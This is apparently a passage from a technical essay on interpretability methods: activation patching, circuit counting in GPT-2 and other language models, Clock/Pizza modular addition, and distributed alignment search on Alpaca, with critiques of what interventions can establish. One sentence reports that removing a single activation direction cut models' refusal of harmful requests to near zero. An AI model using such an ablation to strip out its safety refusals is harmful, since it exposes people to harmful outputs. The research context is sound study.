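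A little algebra shows why the outputs match. Write "on" as −1 and "off" as +1, so that the parity of several units is the product of their signs, and let Z be an error sign that equals −1 whenever a unit breaks its rule. After two updates, the output of the recurrent network is

S₁(2) = Z₁(2) · Z₂(1) Z₃(1) Z₄(1) · S₁(0)³ S₂(0)² S₃(0)² S₄(0)².

The squares all equal 1, and S₁(0)³ equals S₁(0), so the output is the input multiplied by four error signs. The average of an error sign is twice the unit's reliability minus one. The four averages are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155. The chain copies the input twice, with an average error sign of 0.394 each time, and 0.394² is also 0.155. In both networks, the output therefore matches the input 57.8% of the time from each of the 16 starting states. A tester who only sets the input and reads this output gains no evidence for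 one network over the other, however many times they repeat the test.

The match holds only at this delay. After one update the chance that the output is on can differ by 0.477 between the two networks, and after three by 0.074, so a tester who could choose when to read would separate them. But He and colleagues prove that for any single delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin with the same input-output behavior. The twin has a fresh copy of all the units for each time step. (They chose these examples because the networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory of consciousness treats as a measure of consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.)

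### What a recording adds

Suppose the experimenter also records unit 2 after the first update. Unit 2 copies unit 1 in the chain, but computes the parity of units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent network. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 is on at the start, then 80% of the time the recurrent network's unit 2 ends up opposite to unit 1, while 69.7% of the time the chain's unit 2 matches unit 1. Even with a sensor that misreports 10% of trials, recording this one unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the recurrent network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

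These odds compare the recurrent network with one particular chain. The recurrent network's larger feed-forward equivalent, which has three layers of four units, would give the same recordings in its middle layer as the recurrent network does after one update. To rule out this larger network, the experimenter would have to record at another time or place, or set a unit's value partway through the computation.

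Still, the recording provides evidence that doesn't come from the output, and it requires no intervention beyond setting the starting state, which the input-output test also required. So some of the value of looking inside a network comes from observation alone.

### What only an intervention can separate

He and colleagues also describe networks that an experimenter cannot tell apart by recording some of their units. One example is a parity network with five units, three of which are recorded. The two hidden units follow their rule 70% and 90% of the time in one version, and 75% and 82% of the time in another. The recorded units depend on the hidden ones only through their combined parity, which flips when either hidden unit makes an error. The recordings therefore depend only on the product of the hidden units' average error signs, where the sign is +1 when a unit follows its rule and −1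 when it doesn't. This product is the same in both versions, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. He and colleagues prove that recordings of any length have the same statistics in both.

Without an intervention, no number of trials could distinguish the two versions, but setting a single hidden unit once makes it possible. If the experimenter sets unit 4 after the first update, she erases any mistake it has just made, so the next reading of the recorded units depends only on the reliability of unit 5, which is 90% in one version and 82% in the other. The two versions then differ by at most 0.018 in the probability of any event she could record, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 might take several thousand trials.

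A researcher running a neural network on her own computer is in a better position because she can record every activation. The parallel case for her is two activations that always change together, like the copied nodes in the OR network.

### What a claim costs to establish

He and colleagues express these results with a quantity they call the information distance, D*. The rivals to a claim about a network are all the mechanisms that would make it false. The average evidence a trial gives against a rival is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the true mechanism and the rival. D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, using the mix of trials that makes this amount as large as possible.

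If D* is zero, some rival produces the same data, or data as close to it as one likes, and no number of trials of that kind can establish the claim. This is the situation of the tester who sees only inputs and outputs of the recurrent network and the chain. If D* is positive, the claim can be established, but at a minimum cost. Let α be the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. Any test that respects this limit, and is sure to assert the claim eventually if it is true, needs on average at least

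log(1/α) / D*

trials, where the logarithm is natural.

For example, suppose an intervention on some set of units succeeds 94% of the time, and the claim is that it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest rival is a network in which it succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so

D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, and the minimum is about 293 interventions. The minimum rises to about 1,260 if the success rate is 92%, and to about 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. The 17 trials above come from the same calculation, since one recording of unit 2 contributes about 0.17 on this scale.

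D* depends on the true mechanism, which the researcher does not know in advance, so in practice she has to estimate it from a pilot experiment. The guarantee also covers only the rivals she allowed for. This limit matters little for a success rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a great deal for a claim like "this system is recurrent", because someone may later propose a mechanism that nobody had listed.

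### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The parity networks are artificial, so He and colleagues also examined trained ones. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that tests whether a set of components carries a particular variable. The researcher patches the chosen components from a run on a donor input into a run on a base input, and the intervention succeeds if the output changes to the one the donor's value calls for. Circuit size here means the size of the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold, usually 90%. (The components are fixed units or heads. Some researchers instead fit a map between the network and a proposed algorithm.)

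He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Suppose the base run reads 110010, which has three ones, and the donor run reads 100010, which has two. If some hidden units carry the parity, copying their values from the donor run into the base run after the third digit should switch the network's final answer from odd to even. Ten networks needed two of their six hidden units swapped to pass the threshold, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In one network, the number of units needed fell from four to three during training while accuracy remained at 100%.

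The language-model experiment used the indirect-object task from the previous section. The base and donor prompts differed only in which name was repeated, and the researchers swapped the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained using the same recipe but different random seeds.

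| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
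| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

Three heads is far fewer than the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit because the rest of the model is left running and the search here is only for the heads that carry the information about which name to avoid. The three heads in GPT-2 small are all among the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found by path patching, so two quite different methods agree on where that information passes.

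The head counts themselves are fragile. GPT-2 small passes the 90% threshold by half a percentage point, as does the model with seed 343. At a threshold of 91%, GPT-2 small would need four heads and two of the seed models would need three. The sturdier result is the gap in the column for pairs, where GPT-2 small reaches 46.6% and every seed model exceeds 90%. This gap cannot be put down to the random seed alone, because OpenAI trained its model separately and with a different recipe. Among the five models that do differ only in seed, the counts are the same at 90% and differ only at 95%. Their circuits are also similar in outline, with one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. (The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a different head number in the same layer means nothing.)

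Claims also take more interventions to establish when success rates are this close to the threshold. The test from He and colleagues needed a median of 93,916 interventions to establish that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small, compared with 391 for the pair in seed 81. The usual shortcut is to score every candidate set on one batch of prompts and report whichever passes, which favors sets that passed by luck. This method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The test from He and colleagues accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

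They then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks involved indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. They then recorded in advance claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", and predicted how many interventions each audit would take. They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

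The 220 out of 223 result supports the predictions of how much computation is needed, but it doesn't estimate how often claims about circuits are true, because the researchers registered only claims that had already passed in the pilot. Showing that no smaller set of heads would work takes much more computation, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Where the researchers showed both that a set of heads was enough and that no smaller set was, the circuit size is exact. On capital cities, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, and the models with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three, though all three models answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

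### The readout is still the output

In all of these circuit experiments, the researchers judge whether a swap worked by the network's answer. A skeptic can therefore still object that the interventions are behavioral tests, with two prompts and a list of heads as the input. The objection applies even more strongly to the refusal experiments in the same preprint. He and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of five models, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a stock phrase, which is a cruder measure than many behavioral tests use.

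The skeptic is right that the experiment measures outputs, but the outputs that distinguish the networks occur only under intervention. If no heads are swapped, the experiment is an ordinary test on the base prompt, and all six GPT-2 models answer about 99% of these prompts correctly. When the researcher swaps the best pair of heads, the five seed models give the donor's answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-2 small less than half the time. No choice of prompt can produce this comparison, because a prompt sets all the heads at once.

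D* helps clarify the disagreement because it measures evidence from prompts and from interventions on the same scale, without requiring a special kind of readout for either. For some pairs of networks, prompts provide exactly zero evidence, while interventions provide a positive amount.

That contrast is exact for the recurrent parity network and the chain, whose output probabilities are identical at the tested delay. It is looser for the trained networks, where "same behavior" means the same accuracy. The 30 small networks give the right answer on all 64 possible sequences, but may assign those answers different probabilities. GPT-2 small and the seed models surely differ on many other prompts. So the circuit results show that accuracy on a task does not determine the number of heads that carry the answer. They leave open whether some behavioral test could give a clue to that number, though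 nobody has proposed one that does.

A certificate that a set of three heads suffices also does not rule out other sets that would work as well, as with Yavuz's neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination. He and colleagues checked for it in the GPT-2 models and found a single smallest set in each, at least among the 14 most influential heads. In the seed models, the check covered all 10,296 possible pairs. They did not report such a check for the larger models.

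### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a well-known example of two algorithms for one task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap around after 58 as hours wrap around after 12. The networks they analyzed in detail place the numbers around several circles, each with a different spacing. A network can compute the sum from these circles in two ways.

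The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which sum to 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 sum to 8, and 2 and 8 sum to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the center.

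For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores on one circle, where w is the circle's spacing:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score lowers the network's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle, but the network avoids errors by combining several circles. Both kinds of network reach 100% accuracy.

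Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clock networks from Pizza networks in three ways. First, they measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. This measure, which they call distance irrelevance, was 0.17 in a network they identified as Pizza and 0.85 in one they identified as Clock. Second, they compared how each score would respond to a small change in the vector for a and to the same change in the vector for b. The responses were 99.37% similar in the Pizza network and 33.36% similar in the Clock network, as one would expect if only the Clock multiplies its inputs together. Third, they intervened on the vectors that represent the numbers, keeping only some of the circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between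 a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference.

Distance irrelevance can be measured from ordinary inputs and the network's output scores, so a tester could tell the Clock and Pizza networks apart without intervening, unless she saw only their final answers. The intervention added support for the explanation. Isolating a circle let the researchers compare the scores with each formula, and the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

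The 75% shows that a wrong formula can fit rather well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which tests networks on addition modulo 31, demonstrates this with artificial data, where patterns based on the Clock account for 81% of the variation in scores generated by the Pizza algorithm, and vice versa. The networks in that study had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, so by Zhong and colleagues' measure they are even further from Pizza than the original Clock network.

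Other researchers doubt that the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that work with the same circle. In both networks, the groups they examined traced out a flat disc, the shape that results from adding points on a circle as Pizza does. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close. They then trained hundreds more networks and found that the two designs gave nearly the same distribution of neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. An earlier paper by several of the same people, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues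 that both networks carry out one abstract procedure despite their low-level differences. In that procedure, each group of neurons narrows down the sum to its position in a repeating cycle, and combining several cycles leaves one answer.

Despite these findings, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the output scores, the gradients and the response to losing circles remain. The Clock network's distance irrelevance of 0.85 is also consistent with it depending somewhat on the difference between its inputs, as the later work suggests. The dispute is mainly about how much detail two computations must share to count as the same. A similar question arises when counting attention heads, since GPT-2 small may use three heads for a step that another model carries out with two.

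## Which rule does Alpaca use to compare prices?

The researchers who studied name completion and modular addition took trained networks apart and then described the rule they found. Researchers can also start with several rules that would all give the right answers and test which one the network follows. Wu, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Meta's LLaMA further to follow instructions. Alpaca is long out of date, but researchers still use the method and argue about what it can establish.

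The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts and no otherwise, then gives a price. Prices run from $0.00 to $9.99. The two amounts are always $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ranges. Within these limits, it answers correctly 85% of the time.

### Four rules with the same answers

Wu and colleagues wrote down four rules, each of which computes something different on the way to the answer.

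| Rule | Intermediate variable | Answers yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | This is true and the price is also below the upper bound |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | Both are true |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | The price is within half the width of the range from the midpoint |
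| Bracket identity | The two bounds, held as a single unit | The price lies inside them |

All four rules give the right answer for every price, so Alpaca's correct answers cannot favor any of them. Its wrong answers might help distinguish them, because a mistake about the midpoint would shift both ends of the accepted range together, while a mistake about the lower bound would shift only one. But Wu and colleagues left modeling Alpaca's errors to future work and looked inside the network instead.

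The two boundary rules are compatible. Under both, the network represents the check on the lower bound, and under the left-and-right rule it also represents the check on the upper bound.

### One swap, step by step

The test is an interchange intervention, the kind of patching that He and colleagues used to count heads. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50. The donor prompt has bounds of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The correct answer to both is no, because the base price is too low and the donor price is too high.

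The researcher takes the activations at the site that supposedly holds the variable in the donor run, patches them into the base run, and reads Alpaca's answer. She also works out on paper which answer each rule predicts under the same swap.

Under the left-boundary rule, the variable is false in the base run, since $1.50 is below $2.50, and true in the donor run, since $9.50 is above $3.50. The swap makes it true in the base run. The rule still uses the base prompt to check the upper bound, and $1.50 is below $7.50. Both conditions now hold, so the rule predicts *yes*.

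Under the bracket-identity rule, the swap replaces the base prompt's bounds with $3.50 and $8.50. The price is still $1.50, outside those bounds, so the rule predicts *no*. The midpoint rule also predicts *no*, because the swap moves the midpoint from $5.00 to $6.00. Half the width of the range is $2.50, and the price is $4.50 from the new midpoint.

A *yes* from Alpaca would therefore be evidence for the left-boundary rule. Neither prompt produces that answer by itself, so Alpaca could not give it just by copying the donor's answer.

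Other pairs separate the remaining rules. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $2.00 and $5.00 and a price of $8.00, and the donor's bounds are $3.00 and $9.00. Swapping the bracket gives *yes* because $8.00 is inside the donor's range. Swapping only the midpoint gives *no* because $8.00 is $2.00 from the new midpoint, which is more than half the width of the base range ($1.50).

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the rule predicts:

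IIA = (swaps where the network's answer matches the rule's) / (all swaps tried)

An IIA of 1 means that the network and the rule respond identically to every swap tried.

### How the researchers find the site

The test needs a site to swap, but a variable such as "above the lower bound" may not correspond to any single activation. Suppose a site has two activations, and the network stores the variable in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. The base state is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The donor state is (1, −5), with a sum of −4 and a difference of 6. Copying only the first activation gives (1, 1), whose sum of 2 and difference of 0 match neither prompt. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves this, because one axis then follows the sum. Replacing the base's value along that axis with the donor's and rotating back gives (−1, −3), which has the donor's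 sum and the base's difference.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. In Alpaca, each token has 4,096 activations at each layer, so the rotation R is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. If h_base and h_donor are the two states and m is a list of ones and zeros that marks the rotated coordinates to swap, the patched state is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) · R h_base + m · R h_donor],

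where the multiplication by m and 1 − m goes coordinate by coordinate. Training runs the swap, compares Alpaca's answer with the answer that the rule predicts, and adjusts R to make the predicted answer more likely. Alpaca's own weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues extended the method so that training also determines how many coordinates to swap. They called this version Boundless DAS.

They trained on 20,000 swaps for each rule and tested on 1,000 new ones. They repeated this at seven layers and at each token from the first digit of the price on, and kept the best of three attempts. The table gives each rule's highest score at any site and, for comparison, the approximate score from a random rotation.

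| Rule | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random score is higher for the last two rules because their swaps change the predicted answer less often, so a patch that has no effect is right more often. The gap between the rules is therefore wider relative to the random scores than in the raw scores. The boundary rules beat their random scores by 0.36 to 0.40, and the other two rules beat theirs by 0.10 to 0.12.

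Alpaca seems to complete the boundary checks around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and later copy the result to the last token of the prompt. Each variable takes up 5–10% of the 4,096 rotated coordinates.

The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. The search started at the price, so it would have missed the bracket if Alpaca held it at the earlier tokens, where the prompt gives the bounds, and looked it up from there. Wu and colleagues accept that, in general, a failed search does not prove a variable absent, since a network might also encode it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

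### How independent is the test from behavior?

The researcher specifies which answer Alpaca should give after each swap, and training adjusts the rotation's 16.8 million numbers to produce those answers. The 20,000 training swaps each have a yes-or-no label, so there are about 840 adjustable numbers per label. A high score might show only that the rotation had enough adjustable numbers to produce the desired answers.

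One reply is that the four rules agree on every ordinary prompt, so they should have scored about equally well if the score depended only on Alpaca's behavior and the flexibility of the rotation. Their scores differed, so the score depends on something about Alpaca's internal states. The training process also cannot simply copy Alpaca's behavior, because the labels come from the rule and Alpaca never produces them on ordinary prompts.

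Wu and colleagues also checked whether the fitted rotation worked on prompts unlike those it was trained on. They trained one rotation for the left-boundary rule on a single pair of bounds, $5.49 and $8.49, and tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second. A rotation that had picked out a direction for "the price is more than about $5.50" would fail on the second pair, where a price of $4.00 is above the lower bound. For the left-and-right rule, the IIA was 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

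Another check used a copy of LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task. Fitted rotations reached an IIA of up to 69% at the first layer, close to the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Wu and colleagues could also fit a rotation that made the random network answer "dog" and "give". But the fitted rotation scored 0% on all the checks with changed prompts and on a second random network. So training a rotation can create an apparent effect in a network that cannot do the task, but here the effect did not transfer.

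Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The IIA for the left-and-right rule was 0.71, while Alpaca's accuracy on these prompts is zero. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the answer. Zero seems the wrong comparison, because a patch with no effect would score about 0.5 if about half of the swaps reverse the correct answer, as the random baseline suggests. In those cases, the patch leaves Alpaca's wrong answer in place, and that answer now matches the prediction. The result still supports their explanation, but much less strongly than the comparison with zero implies.

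### When the map does the computing

DAS rests on a general theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present it as an account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. There must be a map τ from the system's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the system to interventions on the algorithm, such that for every permitted intervention i

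τ(Run(system under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i)).

Intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. IIA measures how often this holds for the output.

The definition leaves open which maps to allow, and an example from Geiger and colleagues shows why this matters. One program takes four bits, computes B₁ (whether the first two match) and B₂ (whether the last two match), and outputs whether B₁ equals B₂. A second program also computes B₁, but it computes the output D directly from the four bits and has no variable for B₂. B₁ and D together determine B₂, because B₂ equals B₁ when D is 1 and differs from it when D is 0. A one-to-one map can therefore rewrite (B₁, D) as (B₁, B₂). Under this map, the second program behaves exactly like the first, even when someone intervenes on "B₂", although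 only the map computes B₂.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen with practically any network. Their theorem allows the map to be any one-to-one function of the activations at a layer, where DAS allows only a rotation. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
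- At every layer, each possible output results from some state.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task passes the interchange test perfectly on any network that solves it.

In the price task, no two prompts lead to the same state, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the prompt from the state and calculate the midpoint itself. It writes the midpoint into one coordinate and a record of the prompt into another. When the researcher swaps the midpoint, the reverse map computes the answer the midpoint rule would now give and outputs a state from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists, so the swap produces the predicted answer even if the network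 never computed a midpoint.

The theorem is a particular problem for the claim that interventions add anything to behavioral tests. Any algorithm that passes the interchange test must give the same answers as the network, because making no swap is one of the permitted interventions. The theorem shows that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that gives the same answers also passes. The interchange test then accepts exactly the same algorithms as a complete behavioral test, and the four price rules would all score 1.

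### Aligning untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps and compared three kinds. The first could only select individual neurons, the second could rotate the activations as DAS does, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations nonlinearly.

Their first task was to decide, given two pairs of short vectors, whether both pairs match or neither does. A small network learned this almost perfectly. With rotations, the IIA for the rule that checks each pair separately fell substantially by the third layer, which would usually suggest that the network no longer held the results of the two checks there in a usable form. With the non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most complex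 maps also reached over 80% IIA on the same network with random weights.

The next experiment used the indirect-object task from GPT-2, but in Pythia, a family of language models published with snapshots from throughout their training. The rule is to check whether the second clause begins with the person named first or the person named second, and answer with the other one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the rule perfectly with untrained models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

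The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0, while the IIA of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's performance. That is a reason to prefer rotations, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

The learned maps also had limits. A rule that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. In the indirect-object task, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits particular examples without capturing a general pattern. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

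### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Trouble can also arise without non-linear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

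They first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from algorithms, as Wu and colleagues had. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms on all groups of neurons, and both reached an IIA of 1. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings, even after excluding those that were narrower versions of others. These mappings only assigned ranges of activations to 0 or 1, so the ambiguity arises even without maps as flexible as those in the theorem.

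As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

This is partly because XOR is so simple. Apart from some added noise, it has only four inputs, so there are only 16 ways to pair a base with a donor, and many explanations can pass so few tests. Consistent with this, the counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, though the decline leveled off after four. A language model has far more inputs and tasks to constrain an explanation, but it also has far more internal locations where an explanation could fit. One experiment found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network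 that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which is some evidence that scale does not remove the problem.

Méloux and colleagues question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points. An explanation that predicts a network's behavior and lets people control it might be good enough even if others do equally well. That standard is reasonable for controlling Alpaca's answers but less helpful for finding out which rule Alpaca uses, since incompatible rules could meet it.

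### Simpler maps, new prompts and untrained controls

The most direct reply to the theorem is to restrict the map. A rotation can only select information that is already present in linear form, so it cannot calculate a midpoint and write it into a coordinate. The theorem therefore does not apply to Wu and colleagues' scores. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when researchers have reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variable linearly. Researchers may not have such a reason, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly.

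Fitting a rotation doesn't always work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search with Boundless DAS for the carry in four-digit addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more. In two versions of a model, the best fitted swap produced the exact predicted sum in 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The scores were hardly better on the problems used to choose the swap. Getting an exact sum right is much harder than getting a yes or no right. Although the failure doesn't show that the models lack a carry, it shows that the method can return a negative result.

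Testing on new swaps helps only if they differ from the training swaps in a relevant way. The map that failed on new names would have seemed to work if the test had reused the old ones. Wu and colleagues' test on new bounds is better than their test on 1,000 held-out swaps, because it could have exposed a rotation that depended on a fixed price.

Untrained networks serve as a control for the flexibility of the map, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Rotations pass this control reasonably well, but non-linear maps fail it badly. The control cannot catch errors that depend on what the network has learned. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that occurs even with linear maps.

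Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Its value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another direction, which the model does use, has the value −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The base sentence has "man", so its state is (−3, −1), and the donor has "woman", at (3, −1). Swapping along the diagonal between the two directions changes the base state to (0, 2), so the model treats the subject as plural and continues with "are" instead of "is". The swap has converted a difference in the idle neuron into a change along the direction the model uses, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Testing new sentences would not reveal the mistake, because the neuron registers gender in those too. *Parasite Features* reports such misleading links in real models,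 for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, and concludes that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

The left-boundary result for Alpaca is open to the same doubt. Suppose one direction encodes whether the price is above the lower bound, another pushes the answer towards yes or no, and the fitted rotation links them. If the base price is too low, swapping in "above the lower bound" pushes the answer to yes. If the base price is within the range, swapping in "below the lower bound" pushes it to no. If the base price is too high, the answer is already no, and the swap can only push it further towards no. These are the answers the left-boundary rule predicts, and the link would produce them whether or not Alpaca normally uses the first direction to decide. It would probably also do so with new bounds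 or with irrelevant sentences added to the prompt. The midpoint rule is harder to imitate, because the effect of changing the midpoint depends on the price, so the gap between the two rules' results doesn't show that Alpaca uses the first direction either.

It would be odd for Alpaca to work out whether a price is above the lower bound and then ignore the result, so the boundary rule remains the most plausible of the four. But the evidence for it would be stronger if someone split the swapped part of the state in two and changed only the part that represents the comparison. If Alpaca's answer still changed as the rule predicts, that would show that Alpaca uses the comparison, whereas if the answer stayed the same, the high score would have come from the link.

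## Right answers by the wrong route: planted pathways in four language models

The doubt about Alpaca applies to interventions in general. A patch can make a network give the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and a researcher who looks only at the answer will conclude that the mechanism she expected produced it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. It can be a unit, a direction or a larger part of the network, as long as it is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output when an intervention activates it.

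### A flipped answer in a two-layer network

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four activations at the site, h₁ to h₄, feed three units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

| Unit | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ | Weight on h₃ | Weight on h₄ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
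| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is above zero and B otherwise. Natural inputs produce only four states, two for each answer.

To turn B into A, Grant and colleagues use mean-difference patching, a form of steering that adds the average A state minus the average B state. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the added vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

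| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
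| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

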